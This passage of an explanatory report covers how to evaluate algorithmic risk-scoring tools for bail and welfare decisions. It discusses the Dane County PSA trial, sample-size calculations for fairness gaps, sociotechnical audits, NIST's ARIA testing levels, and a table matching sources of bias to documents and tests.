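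*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports final results for the whole trial, in which the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new crimes were about equally common in both halves of the trial, at 28% and 27%. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

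Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, which officials might have discovered from past records without a trial. The second is that bail decisions seemed to make little difference. They estimate that the decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people, so even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes. The county could not have learned the size of this effect from a datasheet for the PSA's training data.

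The county expanded its use of the PSA before it had these results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county manager announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The council heard the results in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Griffin and colleagues found no harm from the tool, but if there had been any, the county would have exposed all eligible defendants in custody to it for four years.

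### Judges who see a score only half the time

A trial like this can also give a wrong estimate of an effect's size. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees scores in only half of cases may give them less attention than one who always sees them, in order to stay consistent across cases.

Suppose that in 30% of cases a tool recommends cash bail when the judge would otherwise choose a signature bond, and that it agrees with the judge in the rest. The judge follows these recommendations more often as scores become more common, with the rate rising linearly from 20% when almost no cases have scores to 60% when all do. In a trial that provides scores for half of cases, the judge follows 40% of the recommendations, and cash bail becomes 12 points more common in scored cases (30% × 40%). If the county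 then provides scores in every case, the judge follows 60% and the increase is 18 points, so the trial would have missed a third of the effect.

The trial could also exaggerate the effect, because a judge might tire of high-risk warnings and follow fewer of them once they come with every case.

Raji and Liu simulated such behaviour with the Dane County data. The estimated effect on decisions changed up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Because they assumed how judges would react, these figures show that the problem could be serious, not that it occurred in Dane County.

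Their remedy is to randomise decision-makers as well as cases. In the city, some caseworkers would see scores for all their applications and others for none. This requires a good number of caseworkers, because with only one in each group, the city couldn't separate the effect of the scores from differences between the two people. According to Raji and Liu, Dane County's trial had a single judge, so it couldn't have used this design.

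*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends combining randomised trials with ordinary records, which are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. The city could use a trial to estimate how the scores affect its own caseworkers, then check ordinary records from other offices for signs that the effect differs there.

### How many people a comparison takes

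Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of everyone in group A and 12.2% of everyone in group B, a relative difference of 22%, as between men and women in Amsterdam's pilot. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 3,200 people per group, or 6,400 in total.

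| Wrongly flagged in group A and group B | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% and 12.2% | 3,200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

With 800 people in each group, roughly the size of Amsterdam's pilot, the city would have a 29% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12.2%. Even if it found a rate of 10% in both groups, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 3 percentage points in either direction.

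If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, the total needed would rise from 6,400 to about 19,000. The city would need even more people to find out whether the tool had *caused* the gap, because it would have to compare the gap among applicants the tool scored with the gap among those it didn't. If both groups' rates were 10% without the tool, this comparison would take about 24,500 people.

Trials of other services have the same difficulty. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial in Johnson County, Kansas. Among the people the analysis focused on, those in the outreach group had 3.7 percentage points fewer new jail bookings, but the p-value was 0.41. Calculated from these figures, the range of effects compatible with the data runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. It would therefore be misleading to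 report either that the programme had no effect or that it kept people out of jail.

An office that can't reach these numbers can run the comparison for longer, run it jointly with other offices that use the same tool, or admit in advance that it will detect only large gaps.

### Audits that include the users

Most algorithm audits feed a tool different inputs and examine the outputs. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes also varying what users see and measuring how they respond. The researchers tested this on online advertising with 244 paid volunteers, who installed a browser extension. For the first week, the researchers only recorded the advertisements. The next week, they paired the volunteers at random and swapped all the advertisements within each pair.

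People responded better to advertisements targeted at them than to those targeted at their study partner, but they warmed to their partner's advertisements after seeing them for a week. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of targeting's apparent success may come from repetition. An audit of the advertising software alone couldn't have found this change in people's responses.

A bail or benefits tool is harder to audit this way because its users make decisions about other people. Lam and colleagues note that the journalists who investigated a risk tool for bail and sentencing couldn't ethically have asked judges to rule on real cases using a range of algorithms. Dane County kept its experiment acceptable by randomising only the information given to the judge, who remained responsible for every decision.

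The city could start by giving 40 caseworkers the same 50 invented applications as practice, with the score and name on each varied at random. If caseworkers investigated applications with group B names more often at the same score, the city would know before launch that overrides might widen the gap. But people may behave differently when nothing is at stake, so finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring.

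The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends looking beyond the software. Its 2022 guidance on bias, Special Publication 1270, distinguishes systemic bias in institutions, statistical and computational bias in data and models, and human bias in how people think and use information. It warns that addressing only statistical and computational bias leaves the other two kinds in place. The guidance is a framework for thinking about bias, so an office would still have to design its own tests.

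NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) comes closer to a test procedure. Its *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing examines what happens in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each was a chatbot for one of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals or planning travel. In the field tests, people chatted with an application for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

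NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Comparisons along a row are also rough, because each level uses a different mix of questions. Still, the television guide did worse with ordinary users than with prepared questions, while the meal planner did much better. In the field tests, users' answers produced a riskier score for the television guide than the trained annotators' answers did, and a safer score for the meal planner.

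None of this directly covers a tool that scores people for a caseworker, and the example scores aren't broken down by group. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. An office could use the same order of tests, with caseworkers as the field testers, and add comparisons between groups.

### Overrides, interviews and a rule for stopping

A log of overrides is most useful if it includes what the caseworker saw. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from documents in an online system, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained those documents, so they could examine the same material as the judges. In Dane County, some of the information came up only in conversation. The city's caseworkers also work largely from files, so the city could save a copy of each file as it was when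 the caseworker made the decision.

Interviews can reveal harms that are missing from the logs. Two people may each count as one wrongful flag, even though one lost an hour and the other lost three days' pay to attend meetings. Some applicants may have withdrawn when an investigator called, and the log would list them only as closed cases. The city should therefore interview people who withdrew as well as those it investigated. A few dozen interviews could reveal such a problem but not how common it is.

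Applicants could also help decide what the city measures. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces algorithm audits back to social scientists' studies of discrimination in housing and employment. Those studies often began as collaborations with affected communities, but scholars have argued that they later moved away from this. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to the whole project before the pilot, and the city could have asked it what evidence would change its mind.

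Once the tool is in use, checking it repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the city tested for a gap ten times as results accumulated, each time at the 5% level, it would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at roughly the 1% level each time would lower the overall chance to about 5%, but the city would be slower to notice a real gap.

A sensible rule treats the two mistakes differently. The city could pause the tool on fairly weak evidence of harm, because a pause does little harm if caseworkers can return to the old process. It could require stronger evidence before making the tool permanent. It could also set a date on which the tool stops unless it has met its targets. Someone outside the project team should apply the rule, since the people who built a tool have reasons to keep it running.

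### Objections to evaluating the whole system

Critics of this approach can rightly say that "the whole system" has no fixed boundary. The benefit tool depends on the application form, which depends on the city's budget, which depends on national politics. Every evaluation leaves something out, but publishing the boundary lets others challenge the choice. For example, if the city counts only people who applied, a charity could point out that many immigrants gave up on the form, and the city could include them next time.

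It may also be impossible to divide the blame between causes. Imagine that the city tries two versions of the form, with and without scores, and measures the difference between groups in wrongful investigations:

| | Original form | Translated form |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without scores | 4 points | 1 point |
| Caseworkers with scores | 6 points | 2 points |

The scores add 2 points to the gap with the original form but only 1 with the translated one, so no fixed part of the gap can be attributed to the tool. The city can still tell which change would help more. If it now uses the scores and the original form, translating the form would cut the gap by 4 points, while dropping the scores would cut it by 2.

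Many offices don't record race, ethnicity or disability, and some may not be allowed to. They could ask applicants to volunteer this information, but volunteers may differ from other applicants, so the city should compare their flag rate with everyone else's. A statistical office could instead link the records and return only totals. Guessing group membership from names or addresses costs less but tends to hide gaps. If groups A and B were the same size and the tool wrongly flagged 10% of A and 20% of B, a city that guessed wrong for a tenth of each group would measure rates of 11% and 19%.

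A more serious objection is that a live trial could harm people by exposing them to an unfair tool. But launching the tool without a trial exposes everyone to it, and the existing process may also be unfair. The case for a trial is strongest when people don't know whether the tool or the existing process is better, a test that affected no decisions has found no serious fault, and staff can quickly reverse mistakes. If a wrongful flag could leave a family without food for a month, the city should remove that consequence before it starts a randomised trial.

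Cost is an obstacle, especially for outsiders. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) notes that auditing advertising platforms from outside takes substantial money, effort and time, and discusses audits in which a platform gives independent researchers special access. An office that evaluates its own tool already has that access. It can also start by counting past decisions and scoring applications in the background, which cost much less than a trial. If the tool fails at this stage, no trial is needed. A small town may still be unable to afford a trial by itself. Ten towns with 640 applicants each could run the same trial, which would give them 6,400 applicants in total and could also show whether the tool works differently from one office to another.

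### Matching each source of bias to a document or test

An office with little money can start by checking for the faults it has most reason to suspect. The table lists where it might find each one.

| Source of bias | Document that could reveal it | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group in the data | Datasheet with counts by group | Error rates for each group |
| Past decisions recorded unfairly | Datasheet that explains who made the records and how | Investigators re-examine old files with names hidden |
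| Accurate records of an unfair situation | Datasheet that describes the setting, such as a form in one language | Interviews with applicants |
| A target that poorly represents what matters | Model card that names the target and the reason for choosing it | Comparison of scores with a direct measure of need, by group |
| An unsuitable threshold | Model card with results at several thresholds | Scoring of current applications without consequences |
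| The choice or compression of a model | Model card with results by group | Comparison of the candidate models' errors in each group |
| A prompt that invites stereotypes | System card, if it covers the prompt | Paired applications that differ only in the name |
| Unequal overrides | Log of decisions on flagged and unflagged cases | Practice files before launch, then a randomised trial |
| A feedback loop | Record of where staff looked and why | Random checks of cases that the tool didn't select |
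| Several tools that exclude the same people | Supplier's list of clients that share a model | Linked records from several institutions |
| A change in applicants after launch | Datasheet with the original distributions | Monthly comparison with new applications |
| An intervention that harms one group more | Impact assessment, if its writers foresee the harm | Interviews, and a trial that follows people's later outcomes |
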